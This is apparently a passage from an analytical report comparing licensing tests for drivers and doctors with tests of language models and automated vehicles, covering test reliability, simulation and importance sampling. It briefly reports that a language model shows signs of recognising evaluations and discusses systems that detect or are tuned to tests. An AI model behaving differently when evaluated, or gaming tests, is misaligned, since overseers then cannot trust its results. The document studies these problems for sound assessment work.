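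A short test would be cheap to repeat after every update, but Koopman and Wagner think that a full-scale road-testing campaign for each new version would probably be unaffordable. Some systems might also change between updates. IDA's *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016) warns that systems that keep learning can respond differently to the same inputs over time, which makes comprehensive testing impractical.

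However, the British retests showed that it is easy to overestimate how consistently people drive. No licensing test measures how a driver performs after a sleepless night, while a fixed version of a program is at least unaffected by fatigue.

### One fault in every car

If an examiner wrongly passes a learner, the result is one more bad driver. If an authority licenses 1,000 people, each with the 1.6% chance of being brittle used in the example above, about 16 will be brittle, and very probably between 8 and 24. If it licenses 1,000 cars that all run one program with the same 1.6% chance, most likely none will be brittle, but there is a 1.6% chance that all 1,000 will be. The average is the same in both cases, but an authority that wanted to avoid the worst outcome would need more confidence in the program than in any one learner.

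When cars share a fault, one incident is also evidence about the rest of the fleet. After one Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus, NHTSA judged from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before. No police officer would conclude that about other motorists from one person's offence. The company can then correct the fault in every car. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two problems that Waymo has to correct this way, which led to its recall of all 4,488 vehicles in November 2026.

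Human drivers share weaknesses too, so their failures are not fully independent. Most see badly at night, and one icy morning can catch out thousands. But these weaknesses are familiar, and road engineers and lawmakers have had a century to allow for them with street lights, speed limits and gritting lorries.

### Candidates that detect the test

So far, the brittle candidate has passed as often as the competent one, but a candidate that behaves differently under test can pass more often. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had equipped about 482,000 diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

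If a candidate might detect the test and adapt to it, a pass can count against its competence. Suppose an honest, competent system passes 64% of the time, and a system that adapts to the test always passes. An assessor who starts with even odds between the two should, after a pass, put the odds at 25 to 16 in favour of the system that adapts.

Human candidates also behave better for the examiner, but authorities know from long experience roughly how people drive afterwards. A machine can behave differently during a test without a deliberate cheat. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a language model released in November 2026, reports more signs that the model can recognise an evaluation.

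Volkswagen's cars had passed their laboratory emissions tests for years. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable equipment to a few diesel cars and measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

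## Medical examinations taken by doctors and by language models

Doctors in the United States must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of tests. Language models now score higher than most doctors on written questions of this kind. Medicine therefore allows a comparison between two kinds of candidate with similar test results, and researchers have also studied what happens when each deals with patients.

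### One patient is a poor guide to the next

In the early 1970s, researchers at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched doctors and students work on simulated patients, hoping to identify a general skill of clinical reasoning. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, reports that doctors and students alike thought of several possible diagnoses within minutes, then gathered information to confirm or exclude them. The experts' early guesses were better. But success on one case poorly predicted success on the next, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

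A doctor who quickly recognises a heart attack may still miss a thyroid disorder, because each diagnosis depends mostly on knowledge of that condition. This is called *case specificity*. Researchers later observed it with practically every method of assessment, according to *The assessment of professional competence* (van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues, 2010).

Experience does not seem to remove the problem. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* (Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2021), 18 anaesthetists with an average of about eight years in practice each took charge of two simulated emergencies. The correlation between the two performances was 0.22 for technical skill and 0.21 for behaviour such as teamwork and decision-making. With so few doctors, either true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6, but the results agree with the older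 research.

Doctors can be reliable even when the correlation between cases is low. If every doctor handled 95% of cases correctly and the errors fell at random, the correlation would be zero, yet patients could trust any of them.

### How many cases an examination needs

Examiners deal with case specificity by using many short cases. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts how much this helps. If r is the correlation between scores on two single cases, the consistency of the average score over k cases is:

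kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The answer is the correlation to expect between two examinations of the same length with different cases. If r is 0.2, an examination with 16 cases has a consistency of:

16 × 0.2 / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 3.2 / 4 = 0.8

The formula works because averaging over many cases reduces the effect of luck but not of ability. When r is 0.2, general ability accounts for a fifth of the variation in scores on a single case, and the rest depends on how well the case happens to suit the candidate. Averaging over 16 cases divides the variation due to luck by 16, from 0.80 to 0.05, and leaves the 0.20 due to ability unchanged. Ability then accounts for 0.20 out of 0.25, or 80%, of the variation in average scores.

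Examiners often treat 0.8 as the minimum, and a licensing examination should do better, according to van der Vleuten and Schuwirth (2005), in *Assessing professional competence*. If the correlation between cases is 0.3, ten cases are enough to reach 0.8, but if it is 0.1, an examination needs 36. Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth also collected estimates of consistency for different methods and lengths of testing:

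| Method | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner watches the candidate with real patients, then asks questions | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Candidate moves through short stations with simulated patients | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Candidate writes answers about short cases | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The ranking means little because each row comes from a single study. More importantly, every method becomes more reliable as the test gets longer, and methods that rely on an examiner's personal judgement can be as reliable as highly standardised ones. Multiple-choice questions reach a reliability of 0.62 in an hour, probably because a candidate can answer so many of them in that time.

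The British driving test looks short by this standard. When learners took it twice, the correlation between their results was 0.25. If the formula holds for driving, an examiner would need to combine the results of 12 tests, or eight hours of driving, to reach a reliability of 0.8. A driving licence depends on one drive with one examiner, whereas *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing medical trainees, warns against basing important decisions on too few observations, by too few examiners, over too short a time.

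Sinz and colleagues estimated that they would need more than 20 scenarios, each marked by two raters, to reach a consistency of just 0.7. The formula alone would give about nine, but the raters also disagreed about individual doctors, and more scenarios with the same two raters would not correct that disagreement.

The name "case specificity" may also be slightly misleading. *How specific is case specificity?* (2006) analysed the results of 6,342 graduating medical students in Canada, whose examinations each had about 35 written cases. About 80% of the random variation in their performance was between questions on the same case. A student could apparently get the diagnosis right and then choose the wrong treatment for the same patient.

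### Examination scores and later practice

Several studies have compared doctors' examination scores with what later happened to their patients. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed doctors in Ontario and Quebec for their first 2 to 12 years of practice. They had all taken a Canadian examination with 20 simulated patients, as well as a written one. The study counted complaints that the medical authorities had investigated and judged valid.

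*The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini and colleagues, 2014) studied deaths among patients in Pennsylvania with heart attacks or heart failure. The patients' doctors had all trained abroad and taken the second part of the USMLE. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) looked at newly trained hospital doctors and the examination they take after training to be certified as specialists in internal medicine.

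| Source | Doctors | Difference in score | Difference in outcome | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamblyn and colleagues | 3,424 | Two standard deviations lower in communication | 38% more valid complaints | 18% to 61% |
| Tamblyn and colleagues | 3,424 | Two standard deviations lower in written clinical decisions | 51% more valid complaints | 25% to 84% |
| Norcini and colleagues | 2,525 | One standard deviation (about 20 points) higher | 4% lower risk of death in hospital | about 2% to 8% |
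| Gray and colleagues | 6,898 | Top quarter, against bottom quarter | 8% lower risk of death within 7 days | 3% to 13% |

Two standard deviations is roughly the gap between a candidate who beats 84% of the others and one who beats 16%.

As with driving tests, higher scores are associated with better outcomes, but the differences are modest. In Gray and colleagues' study, 3.5% of patients died within seven days, so an 8% reduction means about three fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. That difference matters to a health system but would not help a patient much in choosing between two doctors.

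How well an examination predicts complaints depends on what it covers. In the Canadian study, scores for taking a patient's history, examining the patient and solving problems did not predict complaints, even those about quality of care. Scores on the written questions about clinical decisions predicted complaints much better, perhaps because the designers had chosen points where doctors tend to make mistakes that harm patients. The communication score also predicted complaints, even though it came from only three or four of the 20 cases and was not very consistent. A longer test of communication would probably have shown a stronger link.

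Complaints are an imperfect measure of bad care because a polite doctor can make serious mistakes without drawing complaints. Tamblyn and colleagues also measured complaints per year in practice rather than per patient, so busier doctors had more opportunities to attract them.

Deaths are a more direct measure, but they are hard to attribute to one doctor because a hospital patient may also depend on emergency staff, radiologists, consultants and whoever is on duty that night. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), a commentary on medical education, makes this objection to a later National Board of Medical Examiners study of USMLE scores. It also notes that examination fees paid for the study and that no outside group has the scores needed to repeat it.

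Its other main objection is that hospitals use USMLE scores to select trainees. Candidates with high scores may get better training and jobs, and their patients may do well for that reason. The objection also applies to Norcini and colleagues' result. Gray and colleagues partly addressed the problem by comparing doctors within the same hospital, but these doctors had still trained in different places.

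Gray and colleagues also found no detectable difference in any patient outcome between doctors whose training programmes gave them high ratings at the end of training and those given low ratings. Long observation is therefore not necessarily more informative than an examination, perhaps because supervisors apply different standards or avoid giving low ratings.

### Language models on licensing questions and simulated cases

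Language models passed written medical exams some time ago. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered about 96% of the questions in a standard set modelled on the USMLE. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the questions can hardly distinguish between them because scores are already so close to the maximum. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote that models had "aced multiple choice medical exams" but that real patients do not come with a list of answers, according to Maginative's *Microsoft's MAI-DxO Crushes Doctors at Medical Diagnosis while Cutting Costs*.

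Microsoft therefore built a test in which the candidate starts with limited information and must ask questions, order medical tests and decide when to diagnose. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses language models to imitate a panel of doctors. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors. The doctors had to work without textbooks or colleagues, which made the comparison unfair to them.

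In October 2026, Microsoft published a further study in *Science*, in which generalist doctors could use reference materials. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the results:

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

MAI-DxO's lead is too large to come from a few lucky cases. Case specificity is also easier to overcome when testing machines, because a developer can test one system on hundreds of cases. The 2025 test used 304, more than any licensing authority could give every doctor, and a score of 85% on that many cases has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

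But the margin of error applies only to cases like those in the test. A journal chooses cases because they are unusual and instructive, and each one has a known diagnosis. Many people who visit a doctor have something minor, several problems at once, or symptoms that nobody ever explains.

The two rows also suggest that a case can be hard for doctors without being hard for MAI-DxO. The doctors did 11 percentage points better on the typical cases, while MAI-DxO did slightly worse. It is reasonable to expect a doctor who can solve the hardest cases in a journal to handle an ordinary one. The results support that inference less for MAI-DxO, although it did well on both sets.

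The link between scores and patient deaths may not hold for a machine either. If a language model scored 40 points more than the average doctor in Norcini and colleagues' study, their result would imply about 8% fewer deaths among its patients, but this would be a poor prediction. Doctors with higher scores may also be more diligent or better trained, and all doctors can examine a patient and prescribe treatment.

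### When patients and clinicians use the models

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised study first posted in 2025, tested whether a model's medical knowledge reaches the people who need it. Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever source they liked. The researchers also gave the ten situations directly to the models.

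| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | about 95% | about 56% |
| People using the models | under 35% | under 45% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. Some left out important details when describing the problem, and some did not act on a correct suggestion from the model. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with language models playing patients, and those conversations did not predict how badly real people would do. This is a reason for caution about any test with simulated patients, including Microsoft's.

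The three models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The participants were also acting out a situation with nothing at stake for them. Someone who is really ill may ask more questions and return to the model several times. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients in China who used language models over four weeks of medical visits, which is closer to real use. But all the patients had used models for their health before, and the study had no comparison group, so it cannot establish whether the models improved their care.

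Results are more encouraging when a trained clinician uses the model. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool based on an OpenAI model that checked their notes during the visit and warned of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it.

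This is good evidence that a model can help in an ordinary clinic. It is weaker evidence that patients recover better, because the small difference in how many later reported not feeling better could be due to chance. OpenAI also took part in the study. Most importantly, the trial did not test whether the model could do much of a doctor's work, because the clinicians asked the questions, examined the patients and decided whether to accept the advice.

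### What the examination leaves out

A licensing authority can infer more from a doctor's score than from the same score by a language model. In both cases, the score is good evidence that the candidate knows the medicine in the questions. But a doctor has also completed medical school and supervised work with patients, and the authority can rely on that history for much of what the questions leave out. As with the minimum age for drivers, the score itself does not replace that history for a machine.

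Medical educators often describe what an examination covers with Miller's pyramid, whose four levels are *knows*, *knows how*, *shows how* and *does*. Written questions test the first two levels, simulated patients test the third, and only observation of ordinary work tests the fourth. The cases given to MAI-DxO go beyond written questions because the system has to choose what to ask, but it does not have to get an answer from a frightened or forgetful person.

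A doctor's work includes tasks that a correct diagnosis on paper doesn't require. A doctor has to feel an abdomen, notice when a patient looks much sicker than they say they are, and make sure the patient understands the treatment. After the patient leaves, the doctor may also have to chase a missing test result or ask a colleague for help.

Even among doctors, these abilities do not reliably go together. In Tamblyn and colleagues' study, the correlation between communication and overall written scores was only 0.14, or 0.23 after correcting for the inconsistency of both tests. A high written score was therefore weak evidence that a doctor could communicate well with patients, and Canada tested communication separately. The United States ended its examination with simulated patients in 2021, so it now relies more on medical schools and supervised training to check these skills.

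Examinations can also change what candidates learn without making them better doctors. When van der Vleuten and colleagues introduced stations with simulated patients at their medical school, students began memorising the examiners' checklists.

One way to find out what doctors usually do is to send them actors posing as ordinary patients, without telling them which patients are actors. An assessor could test a language model already in use the same way, at much lower cost. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that real people should hold at least some of those conversations, because a model playing the patient may describe its symptoms more clearly than a real patient would.

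## Driving tests designed for automated vehicles

Engineers at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles, have designed a driving test for these vehicles. One part assesses reliability indirectly by checking basic skills in a list of set situations, much as a licensing examiner does. The other assesses it directly by estimating how often the vehicle would crash in ordinary traffic. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) describe both parts in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* and try them on Autoware, an open-source automated driving system that many researchers use.

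### Fourteen scenarios

The first part, the Driver Licensing Test, is a *scenario-based test*, which puts a vehicle through chosen traffic situations on a track or in simulation. Its 14 scenarios include a car cutting in, a pedestrian crossing the road and a vehicle joining a roundabout. By the team's count, they represent 71.5% of crash types in the study's operational design domain, which was daytime city driving in sunny or cloudy weather with a 30 mph speed limit.

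Each scenario has 33 to 84 cases, which differ in details such as distance and speed, for a total of 723. Testers run each case three times because the software may respond differently each time. A single collision in any run fails the case, the scenario, and the vehicle.

The cut-in scenario is based on 11,701 real cut-ins from recorded traffic. Two numbers describe each one: how far ahead the other vehicle was when it began moving into the car's lane, and how much its speed differed from the car's. In the test, the other vehicle keeps a constant speed and doesn't react to the car, so these two numbers define a case completely.

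The team then worked out how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision. If reaction time is ignored, a car closing at v metres per second on a vehicle d metres ahead must slow by at least v²/(2d) metres per second every second. The team compared this required braking with how hard people braked in real cut-ins, and sorted the cases into five levels of risk. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the boundaries between the levels. The last column shows an example for a car closing at 4 metres per second, or 9 mph.

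| Risk level | Braking needed (m/s²) | Compared with human braking in cut-ins | Example gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | under 0.27 | gentlest 20% | 40 m |
| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 | next 70% | 8 m |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 | next 9% | 3 m |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 | hardest 1% | 1.5 m |
| Infeasible | over 7.06 | more than tyres can manage on a dry road | 1 m |

The test leaves out trivial cases, which need hardly any response, and infeasible ones, which no car could survive. It samples cases from the other three levels, most densely at high risk.

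Many human drivers would probably fail the hard cases. In the medium-risk example, the vehicles collide after 0.75 seconds if the car doesn't brake, and a surprised driver needs about 1.5 seconds to react, so a person would have to anticipate the cut-in. Failing a hard case therefore doesn't show that a system is worse than a human driver. It would help to know how many of the cases ordinary drivers pass.

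### Autoware's results

In 2025, Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios and failed eight, according to the paper's results table, although the introduction gives the number of passes as eight. Some of the failures were in easy scenarios. In one that the team classed as low risk, a pedestrian stepped out 14.7 metres ahead, and Autoware braked too late and too gently to avoid a collision.

In 2026 the team renamed the test the Behavioral Competency Test and published new results for Autoware, using 783 cases.

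| Scenario | Cases with a collision, 2025 | Runs with a collision, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in | 14 of 46 | 0% |
| Car follows another vehicle | 0 of 40 | 0% |
| Vehicle drifts over from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 51 of 51 | 71% |
| Vehicle turns left in front of the car | 21 of 57 | 56% |
| Car turns left across traffic | 0 of 53 | 3% |
| Vehicle turns right in front of the car | 39 of 72 | 3% |
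| Car turns right | 11 of 37 | 32% |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 26 of 33 | 79% |
| Pedestrian uses a crossing | 0 of 50 | 0% |
| Car joins a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 7% |
| Vehicle joins a roundabout in front of the car | 55 of 74 | 46% |
| Stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane | 0 of 84 | 0% |
| Traffic light changes | 0 of 40 | 0% |

Autoware again passed six scenarios, but a different six. Some of the test cases had changed, which may explain part of the difference. But the scenario in which a vehicle turns right in front of the car had 72 cases both times, and the number with a collision fell from 39 to three. That change is far too large to be luck, so the software or the set-up had presumably changed too. Autoware passed the scenario for joining a roundabout in 2025 but failed it in 2026, so the earlier pass was not a reliable guide to the system tested later.

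### What a pass can hide

Three runs without a collision are weak evidence about driving software that causes collisions only some of the time. If a case ends in a collision one time in ten, the vehicle will avoid a collision in all three runs 73% of the time. In 2026 tests of Autoware turning left across traffic, five of the 91 cases produced a collision, and none of the five did so in every run.

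A vehicle can also pass by being too cautious, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out. An autopilot that always gives way at an empty junction may pass a safety test there, but it will hold up traffic. When Autoware followed another car at a steady speed, it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind, whereas the paper's normal range is 0.9 to 2.2 seconds. The 2026 test also grades how cautiously the vehicle behaves, but the grade doesn't affect whether it passes.

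Autoware passed the cut-in cases, but it seems to have responded to all of them in much the same way, which happened to be enough each time. Its average braking was between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s² in all 108 runs, although the braking that the cases called for ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 m/s². An examiner who watched a learner handle 36 cut-ins would probably conclude that she could judge how hard to brake, but Autoware's results give little reason to conclude the same about Autoware.

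A run without a collision may show no skill. Autoware avoided an oncoming vehicle in 44 of 153 runs in 2026, but it never steered out of the way. In 24 of those 44 runs, the danger passed and the run ended before the two vehicles met.

The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, on the real track. Robotic platforms carried a dummy car that turned left across the Tesla's path and a dummy child that crossed the road. The Tesla avoided a collision in all ten cases, five in each scenario. The team meant this only to demonstrate the method. Even if the ten cases had been a random sample, a system that failed a quarter of such cases would have about a 6% chance of passing them all.

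### Making rare dangers common

The second part of the assessment, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate. It simulates Mcity's streets with other traffic, including drivers who occasionally overlook another vehicle or a red light. The system under test drives laps, each ending when the system finishes the route or crashes. But the team uses a human crash rate of three per million miles, and measuring the crash rate of a system that safe would take far too many laps.

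*Importance sampling* makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of a particular sequence of events x in real traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. After n simulated drives, the estimated crash rate per drive is:

(1/n) × [c₁P(x₁)/q(x₁) + c₂P(x₂)/q(x₂) + … + cₙP(xₙ)/q(xₙ)]

Here c is 1 for a drive that ends in a crash and 0 for any other. Each crash counts in proportion to how likely it would be in reality.

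Suppose that at one junction another driver runs the red light in one crossing out of 10,000, and the car under test crashes in half of those crossings, so its true crash rate is one in 20,000 crossings. The simulation makes the other driver run the light in one crossing out of ten, so each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or one thousandth. In 1,000 simulated crossings there will be about 100 red-light runners and 50 crashes. Those 50 crashes count as 0.05 of a crash, and dividing by 1,000 crossings gives the correct rate of one in 20,000. Without importance sampling, it would take about a million crossings to see 50 crashes.

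In Mcity's version, the program looks at each moment for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash. It can make that vehicle's dangerous move up to 3,000 times more likely, but it caps the probability at 10% at junctions and 1% elsewhere.

The estimate is correct on average, but the result of a single test can still be badly wrong. Suppose the car in the example also has a fault that makes it crash in one ordinary crossing out of 10,000. The simulation doesn't make ordinary crossings more dangerous, so a test of 1,000 crossings has a 91% chance of including no crash of this kind. The estimate will then be about one in 20,000, a third of the true rate. If one such crash does occur, its weight of 1.11 raises the estimate to about one in 860.

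Mcity's program predicts how dangerous a situation is from how a human driver would handle it, so it is good at making situations that are hard for people more common in the simulation. A fault that no human driver would have may remain as rare in the simulation as it is on the road.

### A thousand times the human crash rate

After about 3,500 laps, the team estimated that Autoware would have 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, or about one every 330 miles. This is about 1,000 times the human rate, so Autoware would still be less safe than a human driver after allowing for any reasonable doubt about the method.

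Autoware is also an easy case for the method. A system that crashes every 330 miles would crash about 30 times in 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation, so importance sampling was hardly necessary. The method would be much more useful for a system that crashed about as rarely as human drivers do, but the Autoware result is little evidence of how accurate it would be for such a system.

The laps also revealed faults in Autoware that a list of separate scenarios could easily miss. In a small roundabout, another vehicle edged into Autoware's path. Autoware planned a new path, hit an internal error and stayed where it was. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. Autoware's developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

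In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction, although it had a green light to turn left. Its software for predicting other vehicles' movements ignored traffic lights, so it predicted that a car on the crossing road would drive through a red light. Autoware had passed all 40 traffic-light cases in the licensing test, but none of those cases included another vehicle.

A third fault was that Autoware did not slow down for drivers who were about to take its right of way, and reacted only once they were in its path. There was already a strong hint of this in the licensing test, where Autoware failed 55 of the 74 cases in which a vehicle joined a roundabout in front of it.

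The crash rate excludes laps in which the system got stuck, so the roundabout fault didn't count towards it. A driver who stopped dead in a roundabout would fail a British test if the stop endangered anyone.

### Why passes do not add up to a failure rate

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue that scenario-based testing lacks the statistical foundation needed to support safety claims. One of them, Strigini, had raised similar problems in earlier work on software reliability. The group calls for a rule for when to stop testing, an estimate of the remaining risk, and evidence that the simulation matches the road. They also question whether scenario-based testing is always the better way to find faults.

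They propose measuring the *probability of failure per scenario*, which is the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario picked at random from all those it meets in use. As with a human driver's overall fault rate, each kind of scenario contributes its share of all scenarios multiplied by the probability of failure within it. A list of passes and failures doesn't give those shares or probabilities. Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs away from a crossing. If one scenario in 1,000 were like that, these collisions would add about 0.0008 to the probability of failure, but if it were one in 100,000, they would add only 0.000008. The test cases are also deliberately harder than most real encounters, so 79% is not the failure rate for an ordinary pedestrian.

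The Driving Intelligence Test weights events by their real frequency, so it largely meets this objection if its simulation is accurate. The licensing test does not weight events this way, though the team has since tried to give it a stopping rule. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably also pass similar ones. A pass on a harder case covers a smaller range of similar cases. Testers add cases until the passes cover enough of the scenario to reach a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

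For cut-ins, the 95% depends on the assumption that the software has no hidden failures within the range covered by a pass. Autoware did not always meet this assumption. In one run, a vehicle turned right in front of it when it was 1.25 seconds from a collision, and Autoware crashed without braking. In the other two runs of the same case, it was 1.26 to 1.28 seconds away, and it braked and avoided the collision. A tester who saw only those two runs would have misplaced the boundary between what Autoware can and can't handle.

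*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes an existing rule in ISO 21448, an international safety standard, for deciding when a vehicle has been driven far enough to stop testing. The rule uses the zero-failure mileage limit, which is the distance the vehicle must drive without a failure. It is valid only if the driving sufficiently covers the relevant hazards, including ones that nobody has identified yet. If a failure occurs, the tester may not simply extend the drive until the results are good enough, because extra chances make an unsafe vehicle more likely to pass.

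### When scenarios find more faults, and when miles do

Zhao and colleagues show that difficult scenarios may or may not reveal more faults than ordinary driving, depending on where the faults are. Testers often assume that difficult scenarios reveal more. In the paper's model, there is only one fault, and developers repair it completely once a test reveals it.

Suppose there are ten kinds of scenario and the fault causes a failure in 1% of scenarios of one kind. One tester runs 100 tests of each kind. Another runs 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from ordinary driving. The table shows each tester's chance of finding the fault and, in brackets, the average number of failures per 100,000 scenarios in use after any repair.

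| Share of driving made up by the faulty kind | Equal tests of each kind | Random driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% (4) | 10% (9) |
| 10% | 63% (37) | 63% (37) |
| 50% | 63% (183) | 99% (3) |

Testing by scenario is better than random driving when the vehicle handles a rare kind of situation badly, because ordinary driving seldom includes it. Random driving is better if that kind of situation is common, and its advantage, measured in failures on the road, is much larger because a missed fault in ordinary driving does far more harm.

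The comparison slightly understates the value of scenario tests. A skilled tester can choose cases that are more likely to cause a failure than random ones of the same kind, and staging 1,000 scenarios may be quicker than waiting for them to occur. Still, the number of faults found is a poor measure of how much safer the vehicle has become, because repairing faults that would almost never cause a failure hardly changes the crash rate.

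### Does the simulation match the road?

Zhao and colleagues also propose a way to check a simulator's *fidelity*, or how closely its results match those on the road. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want to be 95% confident that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but with these results they can be only 83% confident. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this only to 91%. After they improve the simulator, the vehicle has 58 near misses in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.9%), and their confidence just reaches 95%.

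Testers can now run 50,000 simulated scenarios, which give a near-miss rate of between 2.7% and 3.0%. This narrow range applies only to the simulator. The check on the simulator allowed its rate to differ from the real one by up to two percentage points, so the rate on the road could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%.

Comparing crash rates in simulation and on the road hardly works as a check on the simulator. A small sample of road driving will usually contain no crashes, so it will match almost any simulator that also produces very few. Similar rates can also come from quite different failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that testers need independent reasons to trust a simulator, such as good physical models and careful development.

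Mcity's simulated human drivers have 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The team had adjusted the simulated drivers' error rates to fit the same Michigan crash data, so the match shows that the adjustment worked. It is weaker evidence about how people would behave around an automated vehicle that drives oddly, for instance by stopping at a green light.

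In the tests of Autoware, the computer also gave the software the exact position of every other road user, so the software did not use cameras or other sensors. The tests therefore could not reveal errors in recognising objects, such as those made by an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her six seconds before the crash, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, according to *Mcity ABC Test* (Peng, 2019), an earlier proposal from the same university.

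### What a list of scenarios leaves out

The 2026 papers revise the coverage of the 14 scenarios to 63.3% of the crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. Almost all of those crashes involved human drivers, so the figure mainly reflects the situations in which people make mistakes. A type of crash can also have many causes, and testing one of them doesn't cover the rest. Liu and colleagues accept that 14 scenarios may not represent all city driving and say that testers can add more.

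A longer list of scenarios would help. Peng compiled 50 from published lists, and 35 of them were suitable for Mcity's track. Companies know the most about their own systems' weaknesses, but Peng found that few would share their hardest cases. The laps in simulated traffic are useful partly because they can produce situations that nobody listed.

A study cited by Liu and colleagues gives a good reason to test ordinary situations first. In that study, more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. However, most driving is ordinary, so ordinary situations could account for most crashes even if unusual ones were much more dangerous per mile.

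### Tuning to a known test

Peng warns that if developers know the exact speeds and distances in a test, they can tune their systems to pass it, and passing may then be very weak evidence of how the systems perform at other speeds and distances. Car makers have responded to published tests in a similar way. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation that rates cars, introduced a crash test that struck only the front corner on the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of small SUVs that had a good rating on the driver's side. Of nine models, counting near-identical twins, only two would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side and one would have been rated poor, according to IIHS (2017).

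David Zuby, IIHS's research chief, explains in Fleet Management Weekly's *Newest IIHS test stymies automakers* that IIHS had encouraged makers to improve the driver's side first if that was quicker. The improvements were also real, and a later IIHS study, *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, examined what the driver-side test had achieved on the road. Preparing for a test can save lives if the test resembles what happens in use.

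Peng thinks that tuning is a bigger problem for automated driving than for crash tests. Damage to a car's body generally increases with the speed of the crash, so a result at one speed is a fair guide to nearby speeds. But driving software can respond quite differently after a small change, as Autoware did when the vehicle turned right in front of it.

One remedy is to keep the test details secret. Peng (2020), in *Conducting the Mcity ABC Test*, proposes drawing cases at random, with the same number of easy, moderate and hard ones for every vehicle. Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, takes a related approach to testing crash-avoidance systems. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* acknowledges that a system tuned to narrow test conditions can score highly and still do worse after small, realistic changes. Since 2026 the programme has therefore also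 varied conditions such as speed, starting position, roadside clutter and glare (*Verification conditions for robustness layers*, 2026).

Randomizing details stops a developer from preparing for one exact distance, but the developer still knows which kinds of scenario to expect. Liu and colleagues think that the changing traffic in the Driving Intelligence Test makes it harder to game, but the route is fixed and the simulator is open-source, so a company could rehearse on the same streets. This practice is useful if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. Otherwise, the system may learn their quirks and score higher without becoming any safer on the road.

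## Crash records and incidents of driverless fleets

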